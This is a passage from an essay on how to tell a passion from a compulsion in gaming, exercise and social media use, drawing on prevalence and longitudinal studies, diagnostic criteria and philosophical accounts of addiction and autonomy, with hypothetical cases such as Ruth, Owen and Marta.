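They also reported more past attempts to control their use. The short writing task probably changed what people remembered, or what they were willing to count as an attempt. It couldn't change how often they had tried to cut down last year, and random assignment should have made the two groups' histories roughly equal. The change matters because failed attempts to cut down are among the core criteria for addiction. If Ruth's friends persuaded her that she was addicted, she might start to remember the weekend she spent hiking as a failed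 attempt to quit.

Anderson and Wood argue that the label could be self-fulfilling, since people who think they can't stop may not try. It could also lead them to the wrong remedy. Someone with a habit may only need to turn off notifications or keep the phone in another room. But the experiment measured what people reported just after the task, not whether they later used Instagram more. The text they read also mentioned harm to mental health, so the word "addictive" may not have caused the whole effect. For someone like Owen, feeling less in control might be accurate, and a stronger desire to cut back might help.

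Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025) collected reactions to the study from two independent psychologists. Natalia Martín-María thought the study's most important limitation was the participants' average age of 44, and wanted it repeated with people aged 12 to 30. The British data from Cheng and colleagues support this concern. Under their lenient rule, 25 percent of users aged 18 to 34 counted as addicted, compared with under 7 percent of those aged 50 to 65. Martín-María also pointed out that people with substance addictions may realize very late, or never, that they have a problem.

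Esther Rincón praised the study's quality but said clinicians have no agreed criteria for diagnosing social media addiction, so they rely on questionnaires. Clinics nonetheless see very serious cases, including children who are failing at school. Patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram. They usually seek help for something else, such as anxiety or depression, and the trouble with social media emerges later. Asking people whether they feel addicted may therefore miss some of those with the worst problems.

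### Whether the problem is still there a year later

A single survey can't distinguish a lasting problem from a bad few months. *Natural course of behavioral addictions* followed 4,121 adults in Ontario, Canada, who filled in up to five surveys between 2006 and 2011. Each time, the researchers asked whether over-involvement in exercise, sex or pornography, shopping, online chat or video games had caused the person significant problems in the past 12 months. They added eating from the second survey.

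This question is about harm, so an enthusiast with no problems can truthfully say no. Averaged over the surveys, 1.4 percent of people reported a problem with gaming, 1.9 percent with exercise and 3.5 percent with shopping. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a pandemic-era meta-analysis with much higher figures of 5.3, 7 and 7.2 percent. The pandemic, the choice of participants and the wording of the question may each account for some of the difference.

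Most people who reported a problem did so in only one survey: 83 percent of the 308 who ever reported a problem with exercise, 76 percent of the 201 with gaming and 64 percent of the 425 with shopping. Nobody reported a gaming or exercise problem in all five surveys, but 11 people reported a shopping problem every time and nine reported a problem with sex every time. These figures somewhat overstate how quickly problems pass, because someone whose trouble began in the final year had only one chance to report it. Few people had sought professional help for gaming or shopping, so treatment probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

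The decline may have another explanation. Reports of every activity were highest the first time the researchers asked about it. Anyone who said yes had to answer a further set of questions, so some people may have learned to say no. The researchers also suggest that the survey may have made people notice a problem and deal with it.

A preregistered study of gaming found even less persistence. Weinstein, Przybylski and Murayama (2017), in *A prospective study of the motivational and health dynamics*, surveyed 5,777 American adults and analyzed the 2,316 who were playing online games both at the start and six months later. They used the nine proposed DSM-5 criteria for internet gaming disorder, which require at least five symptoms together with significant distress. Nobody who met that standard at the start still met it six months later. But only 0.38 percent of players, about ten people, had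 met it at the start, which is too few to show much about how often severe problems last. The researchers had also predicted that players with more symptoms would be in worse health six months later, but found no direct evidence of this.

Weinstein and colleagues found that the number of symptoms players reported was moderately stable over six months, even though the few people above the diagnostic threshold all dropped below it. A player who reports five symptoms in the autumn and four in the spring drops below the threshold without changing much. Estimates of how long problems last therefore depend on the cutoff, just as estimates of prevalence do.

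*Gambling-like gaming, offline leisure, and help-seeking in problematic gaming among Flemish adolescents* (Geudens, Bradt and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast in Belgian teenagers. The researchers surveyed more than 1,700 secondary school pupils who played games in each of three years. Each time, between 1.5 and 1.9 percent met the cutoff for problematic gaming. Of the 344 pupils who answered in all three years, 14 met it at least once, three met it twice and none met it every time. Yet symptom scores one year apart had a correlation of 0.52, so pupils with more symptoms than their classmates tended to have more the next year too.

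Other studies found that problems lasted longer. Borges, Orozco and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health predictors of Internet gaming disorder*, followed students at six Mexican universities. Of the 123 who met the criteria for internet gaming disorder at the start, 44 (36 percent) met them again one to three years later. Dahl and Helmersson Bergmark (2020), in *Persistence in Problematic Internet Use*, combined nine studies of gaming and general internet use and estimated that half of the people affected were still affected at follow-up, usually a year later. Individual results ranged from 24 percent, in the Ontario study, to 84 percent, among schoolchildren in Singapore after two years.

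*Persistence in Problematic Internet Use* also reports that studies with higher prevalence tended to find more persistence. Culture may explain this, since both figures were generally higher in Asian countries. But a loose scale could also raise both figures if it counted many contented enthusiasts, because enthusiasm can last for years. If Ruth scored 17 every year for a decade, a researcher with a low enough cutoff would record a chronic addiction.

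Some very low figures for persistence are also doubtful. In *Prevalence, Sex Differences, and Predictors of Internet Gaming Disorder*, a study of poor rural adolescents, only 66 of the 725 with the disorder (9 percent) still had it a year later. But the researchers had lost 72 percent of the participants by then and filled in the missing answers statistically. *A Cross-Lagged Study of Developmental Trajectories of Video Game Engagement* cites a figure below 1 percent after two years from Strittmatter and colleagues. Dahl and Helmersson Bergmark give 32 percent for what appears to be the same German study. The figures may differ because the lower one is a share of all participants, while the higher one is a share of those who had the problem at the start.

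People can also recover without giving up the activity. In *Natural recovery and gaming disorder*, Jin, Adamkovič and colleagues (2026) interviewed adults in Finland, Slovakia and South Korea. They identified 22 who had once had gaming problems, by their own account, and had resolved them without adequate treatment aimed at gaming. Most still played, but gaming now had a different place among their responsibilities and relationships. These cases suggest that Owen could get better without coming to dislike the game. They can't show how common such recoveries are, because they came from a group of 78 treatment-seekers and competitive players.

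### People missing from the surveys

People with severe problems may be the least likely to keep filling in questionnaires. In the Ontario study, an unusually high 94 percent of participants stayed to the end, but people who missed at least one survey had reported gaming and exercise problems more often than those who completed all five. Only about a fifth of the people the researchers approached had agreed to take part. Borges and colleagues got at least one follow-up response from just 32 percent of their students, and Geudens and colleagues warn that dropout may have hidden lasting problems in their sample.

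These studies also rely almost entirely on self-report. According to *Aggression and Harm-Avoidant Trait Impede Recovery From Internet Gaming Disorder*, none of the 13 longitudinal studies in an earlier review had followed patients with a clinical diagnosis. Recovery in a general survey may therefore poorly predict outcomes for the patients Rincón describes.

A problem can be serious without lasting. Episodes of depression often end without treatment, but the person was still depressed. Owen could lose his job during a bad winter and be playing happily once a week by August. A yearly survey would count him among the people whose problem had passed, although he would still be out of work. If he had asked an assistant not to help him play late at night, it would have been right to refuse in January. Still refusing in August because of what it had recorded in January would be a false alarm.

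## What separates a passion from a compulsion?

Psychologists have proposed telling people like Ruth from people like Owen by how much time they spend on the activity, whether it does lasting harm, whether they have lost control over it, what kind of passion they have for it, and whether they crave it. Each of these tests gets some cases wrong.

### Counting hours

The hours a person spends on an activity are the easiest thing to measure, but they are a poor guide to how that person is doing. In *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming*, Ballou and Van Rooij (2021) surveyed 424 Dutch and Flemish gamers who played 2 to 90 hours a week, with an average of 23. The gamers filled in five questionnaires about problem gaming, which the researchers scored in nine ways, and three about well-being. The researchers then ran 972 versions of the analysis so that the result would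 not depend on one choice of questionnaire or control variable. Higher problem scores were associated with lower well-being in every version. In the median version, a gamer who scored one standard deviation higher on problem gaming scored 0.39 standard deviations lower on well-being. Weekly playing time explained almost none of the remaining variation in well-being.

Musetti and colleagues describe an earlier study that sorted online gamers into four types. "Passionate" gamers played for more than four hours a day and had few psychological difficulties. "Preoccupied" gamers were anxious and depressed but didn't play for especially long. "Disordered" gamers had the worst psychological functioning and played for more than six hours a day, so very long hours may be some reason to look closer. But the researchers used playing time to form the groups, so the differences in time are unsurprising.

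How many hours a person spends on an activity depends on their free time as well as on how strongly they are drawn to it. Ruth can play for 35 hours a week because her job starts at noon. A new father with one free hour a night might spend it on a game he has sworn to give up, losing sleep he needs, and his weekly total would be seven hours. More careful counting wouldn't help. Musetti and colleagues point out that gaming also takes up time away from the screen, such as reading about strategy or talking about the game with friends. Ruth probably does more of that than Owen, so including it would make her look like the one with the problem.

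### Harm that lasts

Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017), in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?*, proposed a definition based on consequences. To count as an addiction, a behavior must cause significant functional impairment or distress, and it must persist over time. They added four exclusions. A behavior is not an addiction if:

1. Another disorder, such as depression or an impulse control disorder, explains it better.
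2. The impairment results from an activity that the person willfully chose, even if it is potentially harmful. Their example is high-level sport.
3. The person is going through a long period of intense involvement, which takes time and attention from the rest of life but causes no significant impairment or distress.
4. The person is using the behavior to cope with something else.

The exclusion for intense involvement describes Ruth well, and none of the published replies seems to have objected to it. The other three exclusions were more controversial. *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (Griffiths, 2017) argued that together they make it "almost impossible for any behaviour to be classed as an addiction". Many people with alcoholism drink to cope, and many are also depressed. Nearly everyone who becomes addicted started willingly. Griffiths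 wrote that if doctors applied the same exclusions to drugs and alcohol, they would diagnose very few addicts. He also noted that Alex Blaszczynski, who helped write the definition, had helped write a well-known model in which some gambling addictions develop from other disorders.

Two other commentaries, one by Thege and one by Sussman, Rozgonjuk and van den Eijnden, also rejected the exclusion for coping. Thege argued that coping doesn't rule out a substance use disorder diagnosis, so it shouldn't rule out a behavioral addiction either. In their reply, *Behavioural addiction open definition 2.0*, Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues (2017) called this a strong argument and narrowed the exclusion to a "temporary coping strategy as an expected response to common stressors or losses". If Owen had started playing late after his mother died, the original wording could have excluded him for as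 long as grief was the reason. Under the new wording, he could qualify if he was still playing that way two years later and it was doing him real harm.

The exclusion for other disorders can still lead to mistakes. Musetti and colleagues cite a study of 3,034 adolescents in Singapore by Ferguson and colleagues, who concluded that other conditions, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, explained problem gaming better than a separate gaming disorder did. Even if they are right about the cause, a depressed teenager who can't stop playing may need help with the playing as well as the depression.

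Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues kept the exclusion for willful choice. They agreed with Griffiths that most problem behaviors begin willingly, but replied that a behavior is no longer a willful choice once it involves loss of control. This answers Griffiths but makes the exclusion circular. To decide whether the exclusion applies, a clinician must already know whether the person has lost control, which is what the clinician was trying to find out.

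The definition still allows for new disorders. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* uses it to separate ordinary daydreaming from daydreaming that disrupts daily functioning and social relationships. Griffiths may therefore have underestimated how many behaviors would meet the definition, at least as other researchers apply it.

Harm alone is a poor test of compulsion, because people often accept harm for something they love. Tunney and James observe in *Criteria for conceptualizing behavioral addiction should be informed by the underlying behavioral mechanism* that many people pursue an activity past the point where it affects their relationships and finances. They think impairment is necessary for an addiction but may not be sufficient. For example, a cellist whose practicing helped end two marriages has suffered serious harm but may still think the music was worth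 it.

Most of the problems in the Ontario surveys had passed by the next survey. This seems to count against calling them disorders, but instability alone can't be a reason to reject gaming disorder if the manuals recognize gambling disorder. A meta-analysis by Sun and colleagues, described in *Editorial* (Casale, Müller and Brand, 2025), found that the two are about equally stable, though gaming disorder may be less stable than major psychiatric disorders.

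### Losing control

ICD-11's definition of gaming disorder includes both harm and impaired control, and a person must show all of its features to qualify. They may have impaired control over when they start and stop playing, how often, how long and how intensely they play, and in what settings.

DSM-5's proposed criteria for internet gaming disorder work differently. They require at least five of nine symptoms, in any of 256 possible combinations. For example, a gamer might be preoccupied with games, want to play more, feel bad without them, lie about playing and play to escape a mood. That gamer would meet the symptom count without having tried and failed to cut down.

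The choice of criteria can greatly change how many people qualify for a diagnosis. Castro-Calvo, King and colleagues (2021), in *Expert appraisal of criteria for assessing gaming disorder*, cite interviews with high-risk adolescents in Korea, of whom 32.4 percent met the DSM-5 criteria and 6.4 percent met the ICD-11 criteria. They suggest that ICD-11 may be better at avoiding false positives. That is plausible, but the lower rate alone doesn't show it, because a stricter rule would flag fewer people even if it excluded some who have the disorder.

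Castro-Calvo and colleagues used the Delphi method to find out which criteria specialists trust. In this method, experts rate statements anonymously, see how their ratings compare with the group's, and then rate them again. Twenty-nine experts on problem gaming completed three rounds, judging whether each criterion was a feature of the disorder, whether it could separate normal from problematic gaming, and whether it predicted a lasting problem or relapse.

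The experts endorsed ICD-11's guidelines on all three counts, except the one about losing interest in activities other than gaming, on which they did not agree. This is the guideline Ruth comes closest to meeting. Musetti and colleagues suggest the experts may have hesitated because people vary so much in how many other interests they have. The experts rejected the DSM-5 criterion of lying about play, along with the already disputed criteria of tolerance and playing to escape a mood.

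Experts can agree and still be wrong. The Delphi method shows participants where they differ from the group, which may lead some to move toward the majority. The researchers recruited experts regardless of whether they favored the diagnosis, but everyone on the panel had studied or treated problem gaming. *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder* has a similar limit. Two raters assessed each of 200 Chinese gamers, and in 94.8 percent of the ratings they said the guidelines had enough information to tell gaming disorder from normal conditions. This shows that the raters found the guidelines clear, but clear guidelines can still classify gamers incorrectly.

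Some evidence for the control test comes from data on players rather than expert opinion. Musetti and colleagues describe an analysis of 2,846 young adult gamers and 746 esports players that mapped how strongly each symptom was connected to the others. Loss of control and continued play despite problems were central in most versions of the map. But in another study they describe, loss of control was among the least stable criteria, and 60.4 percent of the people diagnosed with gaming disorder had a different diagnostic result a year later.

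Ballou and Van Rooij found that playing to escape problems, which the experts dismissed, was the single item that best predicted low well-being. But people who say they play to escape their problems are also saying that they have problems, so the item may be good at finding unhappy people and still poor at finding people who have lost control. Ballou and Van Rooij also found that leaving out the peripheral criteria barely changed the overall link between problem gaming and well-being. However, two questionnaires can have the same average link with well-being and still flag different people.

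The control test can miss people whose surroundings limit their behavior for them. Musetti and colleagues give the example of a gamer who may never have the chance to lose control because official policy prevents him or her from logging in for long periods. If Owen's internet provider cut him off at ten every night, he would get to work on time, and a clinician who asked about the past year might find nothing wrong. It is also hard to assess someone who has never set a limit, because there is no record of whether they can keep to one.

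The question is even harder to answer for children. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues agreed with a commentary by Kräplin that diagnoses should take age into account, and added that children of the same age differ in their ability to make decisions. A clinician would have to work out whether a particular child can't control the behavior or has made a choice that makes sense to the child.

Tunney and James propose testing whether a behavior continues after its reward has gone, rather than asking people about their control over it. Psychologists call the fading of an unrewarded behavior extinction, and addictive behaviors tend to resist it. Some gamblers keep playing long after they stop winning, and people dependent on alcohol keep drinking long after they stop enjoying it. Tunney and James explain this partly by overvaluation. A person who expects a very large reward needs a longer run of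 disappointments before concluding that it isn't coming.

They prefer this test to asking how much a person thinks about an activity, because their analysis of a British gambling survey found that preoccupation did not separate recreational gamblers from those above the clinical threshold. But their test would miss Owen if he still enjoys every match, and it could wrongly flag a doctoral student who finishes a thesis long after it stopped being fun. The student is working for a later reward, and an observer who doesn't know about it could wrongly conclude that there is none.

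### Harmonious and obsessive passion

The psychologist Robert Vallerand defines a passion as a strong inclination toward an activity that a person loves, finds important, spends time on and regards as part of who they are. In his theory, a harmonious passion fits with the rest of the person's life, and they feel free to take part or not. Someone with an obsessive passion feels pressure to take part, even when doing so conflicts with other things they care about.

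Researchers measure harmonious and obsessive passion with the Passion Scale, which Vallerand and colleagues published in 2003. People rate how much they agree with two sets of statements about an activity. In the harmonious set, for example, they rate whether the activity is in harmony with the other things in their life. The obsessive set includes statements that they struggle to control their need for the activity and that their mood depends on being able to do it. Each set has its own score, so a person can score high on both.

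The results for exercise mostly fit the theory. *Addiction, Passion, or Confusion?* reviews research in which obsessive passion was associated with every measured dimension of exercise addiction, including withdrawal, lack of control and giving up other activities. Harmonious passion was associated only with time spent exercising and tolerance. People with a harmonious passion could exercise more without neglecting their responsibilities, while those with an obsessive passion neglected important ones. Greek and Swedish studies also linked exercise addiction more closely to obsessive passion than to harmonious passion.

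These associations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the two questionnaires partly measure the same thing. Someone who reports on the Passion Scale that they struggle to control their need to exercise will probably also report a lack of control on an exercise addiction scale. The results for harmonious passion are more informative because they show that people can spend a lot of time on an activity and want more of it without the other signs of addiction, which is another reason not to rely on those two signs.

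Gaming researchers similarly distinguish engagement from addiction. *Contextualising video game engagement and addiction in mental health* (Moge and Romano, 2020) surveyed 135 adults who played an average of 20 hours a week. Addiction and engagement scores had clearly different relationships with depression, stress and especially anxiety. A habit of coping by withdrawing or giving up partly explained the link between addiction and distress. The sample was small and consisted of volunteers recruited through places such as Reddit, so the result supports the distinction but doesn't show where to draw the line.

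Ruth would probably score high on harmonious passion, because she has removed most of the conflicts between the game and the rest of her life. She might also score fairly high on obsessive passion, since she paces around the flat when the servers go down. If she took a job with morning meetings, her passion would look less harmonious even if she loved the game just as much, because the Passion Scale measures how an activity fits into a person's life.

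### A marathon runner with an injury

Marta, a hypothetical amateur runner, has a sore Achilles tendon. Her physiotherapist tells her to rest for three weeks, and the next morning she runs six miles. She normally trains about eight hours a week, which is unremarkable. She is harming herself, but whether the harm lasts depends on what happens next.

The run would probably raise her score on an exercise addiction questionnaire, because continuing despite harm is one of the usual signs. Such questionnaires may also be more likely to flag people who train seriously. *Prevalence of the Risk of Exercise Addiction Based on a New Classification*, a study in 15 countries, classified 9.5 percent of its participants as at risk. The risk was twice as high among athletes as among leisure exercisers, and higher among people who exercised for skill or mastery than among those who exercised for health or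 social reasons. Competitive sport may make people more prone to addiction, but the questionnaire may also be treating ordinary parts of training as symptoms. The study also questions the framework researchers use.

The theory of passion gives some reason to worry about Marta. According to *Passion and Pacing in Endurance Performance*, harmonious passion helps athletes put long-term benefits ahead of short-term gains. A runner who wants to keep running for decades would normally rest an injured tendon. *Mental Recovery and Running-Related Injuries in Recreational Runners* found that better mental recovery after running was associated with fewer injuries, particularly among runners with a harmonious passion. The measures were self-reported, and runners who aren't hurt may find it easier to feel recovered.

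Marta's reason for running matters most. Suppose she has spent three years qualifying for a marathon that is now five weeks away. She has moved half her training to a swimming pool and told the physiotherapist about the run. She plans to rest all winter and would withdraw if a scan showed a tear. She may be making a bad decision, but she is still weighing the race against the injury and would change her mind if the facts changed. The exclusion for willful choice should cover her, although she isn't a high-level athlete.

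In a second version of the case, Marta runs the same six slow miles, but there is no race. She has started a rest period four times this year, and each time she has gone running by the second day. She hides the runs from her physiotherapist. She has lost control by her own standard, the harm has lasted for months, and she keeps running even though she no longer enjoys it.

A clinician would also want to ask the second Marta about food. In the 15-country study, eating disorders were more common among people at risk of exercise addiction. If she runs mainly to burn off meals, the eating disorder would be the explanation under Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues' definition. She would need help either way, but advice about running would probably not be enough on its own.

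Real runners can be harder to classify. Marta might have a marathon in five weeks, have broken four rest periods, and enjoy some runs but not others. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms in four representative surveys* reports that, among German adolescents, symptoms of gaming disorder lie on a continuum rather than forming a separate group. If exercise is similar, there may be no natural cutoff between devoted runners and compulsive ones.

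### Craving

*Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* (Allache, Auriacombe and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a single symptom, craving, could identify addictions to both substances and activities. It defines craving as an intense, persistent and involuntary desire to use a substance or do something. DSM-5 includes craving among its 11 criteria for substance use disorders, but neither DSM-5 nor ICD-11 uses it as a criterion for behavioral addictions.

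The evidence on craving is strongest for substances. In statistical analyses, craving best distinguished more severe from less severe addiction of the 11 criteria for substance use disorder. It was also the easiest criterion to meet, which suggests that it may appear early. In other studies, people answered short questionnaires on their phones during the day, and stronger craving predicted substance use within a few hours, though it did not always predict relapse. Similar studies have linked rises in craving to gambling and pornography use in the following hours.

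These findings may not carry over to ordinary pastimes. An early sign of addiction is useful in people who take drugs, but if the bar is low, many enthusiasts may show it too. Being able to predict what someone will do next also doesn't show that they have lost control. Ruth looks forward to league matches all afternoon, and her anticipation at six o'clock would predict very well that she will be playing at eight.

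Allache and colleagues accept much of this. They write that researchers can't use craving in the broad sense to distinguish addiction from other motivations, since people also crave food when they fast and company when they are alone. In their account, pathological craving persists even when the person has not been deprived of anything, takes priority over other rewards, and is involuntary and unwanted. They want researchers to spell out this definition whenever they ask people about craving.

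The narrower definition does better, but mainly because of the word "unwanted". Ruth's desire to play is strong, comes ahead of most other things and returns every day, even when she played the night before. She probably didn't choose to have it, but few people choose what they love, and she doesn't want to be rid of it. Owen's desire might be weaker than hers and still meet the definition, because he doesn't want it. Ranking people by how strongly they crave a game could therefore put these two in the wrong order, because the strength of a desire doesn't show whether the person endorses it.

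Brain scans have not settled what separates a passion from a compulsion. Musetti and colleagues cite research in which images of games activated a region of the parietal cortex in people with gaming disorder but not in other people, even after long periods of play. They also cite a study by Dong and colleagues, which found that regular gamers and those who met the DSM-5 threshold did not differ significantly in regional brain features or in communication between regions. Allache and colleagues hope to find a bodily sign of craving, such as a change in heart rate or skin conductance, but acknowledge that researchers have not yet established one for behavioral addictions.

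People can also lose control without feeling a craving. A test that required craving would miss the nights when someone starts playing out of habit and then can't stop.

### What strict criteria cost

Every requirement that protects people like Ruth can delay help for people like Owen. Under ICD-11's usual twelve-month rule, a pupil who starts missing school in September because of a game might not qualify for a diagnosis until the following September, after losing a whole school year. Even under the six-month minimum allowed in severe cases, the pupil would have to wait until March.

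At least 260 of every 1,000 adolescents like those in the Korean study would meet the DSM-5 criteria but not the ICD-11 ones. Some are probably keen gamers with little wrong. Others may have real problems that have not yet lasted long enough or done enough damage to meet the ICD-11 criteria. Musetti and colleagues warn that ICD-11's higher threshold may miss relevant problems. Casale and colleagues describe an article in which Loscalzo and Giannini, despite their criticism of the addiction framework, worry that researchers could fail to investigate new conditions that need treatment.

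Gullo, Wood and Saunders argue that identifying a new behavioral addiction can benefit public health if intervention improves outcomes, but that the criteria must not classify normal problems of living as illness. A diagnosis helps much less when nobody knows how to treat the disorder. Casale and colleagues report, for example, that research on psychotherapy for compulsive buying is still underdeveloped.

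*A weak scientific basis for gaming disorder* acknowledges that a formal diagnosis could have benefits, but asks for much stronger evidence first, including preregistered studies, because people might abuse it. The paper also suggests that researchers explore treating possible underlying problems first, such as low mood or social anxiety. That could help a depressed gamer without a new label, but it would do less for someone like Owen if he is neither depressed nor anxious and just can't get himself to bed.

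## Who decides whether an unusual desire is the person's own?

Defining craving as an unwanted desire returns us to Frankfurt's test, in which a desire is a person's own if the person endorses it on reflection. Other people's tastes are irrelevant to this test, so although Ruth's neighbors may think 35 hours a week is far too long to spend on a game, their opinion doesn't affect whether the desire to play is hers. However, the test assumes that reflection shows what a person really thinks, and philosophers have found several ways it might not.

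### Why a second-order desire should count for more

In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that a second-order volition is just one more desire. Owen wants to play, and he also wants that desire not to move him. Calling the second desire "higher" doesn't explain why it should count as Owen's real view. He might not care which of his second-order desires wins, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which first-order desire wins. Adding a third-order desire only raises the same question.

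Frankfurt foresaw this regress and replied that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with a desire, which leaves nothing further to ask. Watson thought this was arbitrary. The philosopher Adrian Piper agreed, because people can't close a question just by deciding that it is closed. Someone who stops questioning a desire because they are too tired to continue has not given it any authority. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also describe a hypnotist who implants a second-order desire. If the victim then brings their other desires into line with it, they pass Frankfurt's test, even though the hypnotist chose the result.

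Watson instead distinguished desiring something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but he sees nothing good in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the aims and principles that, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", they would say make up a good life. People usually first ask what is worth doing, and their views about their own desires follow from the answer. Owen wants to resist the game because he thinks his job and his sleep matter more, and he can explain and defend that judgment.

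This suggests a better question than "Do you want to have this desire?", which most people would find odd. A friend could ask Ruth what is good about the game and what she would lose if her interest in it disappeared. She would have plenty to say, while Owen might say he would lose some fun and mostly feel relieved. But people can love something without thinking it especially valuable. Ruth may believe volunteering would be a better use of her evenings and still not want to change. It would be strange to conclude from this that the game isn't really her choice.

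### When reflection gives an unreliable answer

Some people endorse part of what they want and disown the rest. *Pleasure and Addiction* (Kennett, Matthews and Snoek, 2013) draws on interviews with 69 people dependent on opioids or alcohol. One loved using drugs and would have carried on if they could do so "successfully", but hated what came with it. Another counted two years on heroin among the best of their life, but gave it up because of the consequences. Neither is simply a willing or an unwilling addict. Their answer to the question "Do you want to want the drug?" would depend on whether they took it to be about the drug or about the life that went with it.

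Upbringing can also produce what looks like endorsement. Watson describes someone raised to believe that divorce is always wrong, who still recoils from it despite seeing no reason to stay married. Such attitudes are easy to mistake for values because people express them in moral language and feel guilty when they act against them. Other people can have a similar effect in adulthood. McConnell and Snoek (2018), in *The Importance of Self-Narration in Recovery from Addiction*, argue that people come to identify with the parts of their life story that others keep confirming. Someone known for years as an addict may find recovery implausible, and may keep living out a story they dislike because it seems to be their own.

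These influences alone can't disqualify a value, since everyone's values come from somewhere. Ruth may have learned to love games from an older brother. It seems fairer to ask whether she would still value the game after thinking about how she came to love it, and whether she has had a real chance to live differently.

People may also endorse a desire because they don't know it is harming them. Pickard (2016), in *Denial in Addiction*, argues that this helps explain why some people keep using drugs despite terrible consequences. They can't see that they have a problem unless they recognize that the drug is causing those consequences, which can be hard to establish and easy to deny. For example, a man may think he drinks because his marriage is failing, when his drinking is the cause of the trouble. His endorsement of drinking could be sincere but based on a mistake.

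But an observer can misuse the idea of denial. If Ruth's sister treats "I'm happy as I am" as typical of an addict, nothing Ruth says can count in her favor. Walker, in *Addiction and self-deception*, discusses Neil Levy's claim that people who believe they are addicted can be just as self-deceived as those who deny it, because they wrongly think they have lost control. *Addiction, Self-Signalling and the Deep Self* argues that it is easy to produce apparent evidence either that an addiction is inescapable or that there is no addiction to escape. An accusation of denial therefore needs evidence other than the denial itself, such as unpaid bills that the person has forgotten or explained away.

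### Addiction as a strong appetite

In 2010 the philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu went further in defending unusual desires. In their liberal account, which Kennett and colleagues set out in detail, they claim that we do not know whether addicts value anything more than satisfying the addictive desire, or whether they act autonomously (govern their own conduct) when they take drugs. They also claim that addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, like those for food or sex. In *The Fiction of Affliction in Addiction* (2010), Savulescu accepts that addicts may be imprudent and have poor self-control, but regards these as ordinary human failings rather than diseases.

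Foddy and Savulescu gave several arguments for this view. Sugar, sex and gambling change the brain as drugs do, yet nobody thinks eating sugar regularly is a brain disease. Most people with a drug habit give it up by age 35, and many cut down for ordinary reasons such as pregnancy, which would be surprising if they had no choice. Laws and social disapproval, rather than the drugs, cause some of the harm. Foddy and Savulescu also thought that disapproval distorts what addicts tell researchers. Since most people look down on pleasure-seeking, an addict has good reason to say "I couldn't help it" rather than "I enjoyed it".

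The liberal account protects Ruth well because she does not have to prove that her choices are her own. It helps Owen less. If he says that he keeps playing against his own judgment, a defender of the account could reply that he is embarrassed about his evenings and has found a respectable excuse. Defenders of an account meant to protect people from others' disapproval can therefore end up doubting someone who asks for help.

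Kennett and colleagues disputed the claim that addicts can't speak honestly about pleasure. Their interviewers told participants that they were philosophers, not clinicians, and found them quite willing to talk about enjoying drugs. Some participants asked whether the interviewers wanted the socially accepted explanation or what they really thought. One group said they used drugs mainly for pleasure, though even they thought drug use was undermining the pleasurable life they wanted. A second group had enjoyed drugs at first but no longer did, and a third said they had never really enjoyed them. People in the last two groups found their own behavior rather mysterious, which is difficult to reconcile with a theory that describes addiction as an appetite for pleasure.

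Interviews with 69 dependent users can't show how common each pattern is. Kennett and colleagues also accept that some people freely choose a life centered on drugs. The dispute is about whether to presume this of everyone. Dill and Holton (2014) suggest a position in between in *The Addict in Us all*. They think addictive desires are the same kind of desire as many ordinary ones, but that people acquire them differently, which affects how strong they become.

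### Changing one's mind at midnight

Levy (2014), in *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, agrees with Foddy and Savulescu that addicts act for reasons. Someone who finds the money, contacts a dealer, drives across town and looks for a private place to take the drug is carrying out a plan, and it is hard to believe that an irresistible urge drives every step. Levy thinks the person judges, at the time, that taking the drug is the best thing to do, but later sincerely judges that it was not. For Levy, the loss of control lies in this switching back and forth, because no new evidence prompts it.

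Levy's explanation starts from the theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and revises them when they turn out wrong. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, normally rises when something is better than expected, and the response fades as the reward becomes familiar. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain registers every dose as better than expected. A reminder of the drug, such as the street where the person used to buy it, then clashes with the belief that the drug isn't worth taking. The brain can resolve the clash by returning to its earlier belief that the drug is worth taking. Once the reminder is gone, the person changes their mind again. Most of the American soldiers who came home from Vietnam addicted to heroin stopped using it with little apparent difficulty, perhaps because they met few of these reminders at home.

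Levy describes the mechanism as somewhat speculative. Some of the indirect support came from experiments suggesting that self-control runs down with use, but large replication studies have since struggled to find this effect. *Criminal Responsibility and Neuroscience* raises the objection that many addicts say they know, even while taking a drug, that they are doing wrong. Levy can reply that people misread their own minds, but that makes the theory harder to test against their reports. It is also a theory of drug addiction, and games don't act on dopamine as directly as drugs do.

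Even if the brain mechanism is wrong, the switching is useful to look for. At breakfast Owen thinks he should not play that night, and at a quarter to one he thinks another match is worth being tired for. He is sincere both times. Watson had noticed the same possibility, writing that some desires "color" a person's judgment only while they last, and that the person tends to regret it afterwards. Ruth's view of the game doesn't depend on whether she is playing, since she gives the same answer on a Sunday morning, on holiday and in the middle of a match.

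In *Addiction and autonomy*, Henden (2023) quotes and disputes Levy's conclusion, from an earlier paper, that an addict who consistently prefers to use drugs has not lost autonomy. Many people take drugs to control their feelings, and when the effect wears off the bad feelings return, often worse than before, so they take more. Over the years, Henden suggests, drugs can crowd out family, hobbies and everything else that used to matter, until the person has no other values that would give them a reason to object. Such a person would consistently endorse their drug use on reflection, because the addiction had shaped the values they judged it by.

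Henden cites a 2006 US government estimate as evidence that many addicts are willing. Officials classed 21.1 million people as needing treatment and not getting it, and only 4.5 percent of them felt they needed it. The figure leaves out people who had wanted treatment and found it, so it overstates how many are content. Henden limits the argument to severe addiction. Without that limit, anyone could say that Ruth endorses her evenings only because the game has crowded out her other interests. Henden also judges whether someone is managing their emotions well partly by social norms, such as how long a person should grieve, and those norms could bring back the disapproval that Frankfurt's test was meant to exclude.

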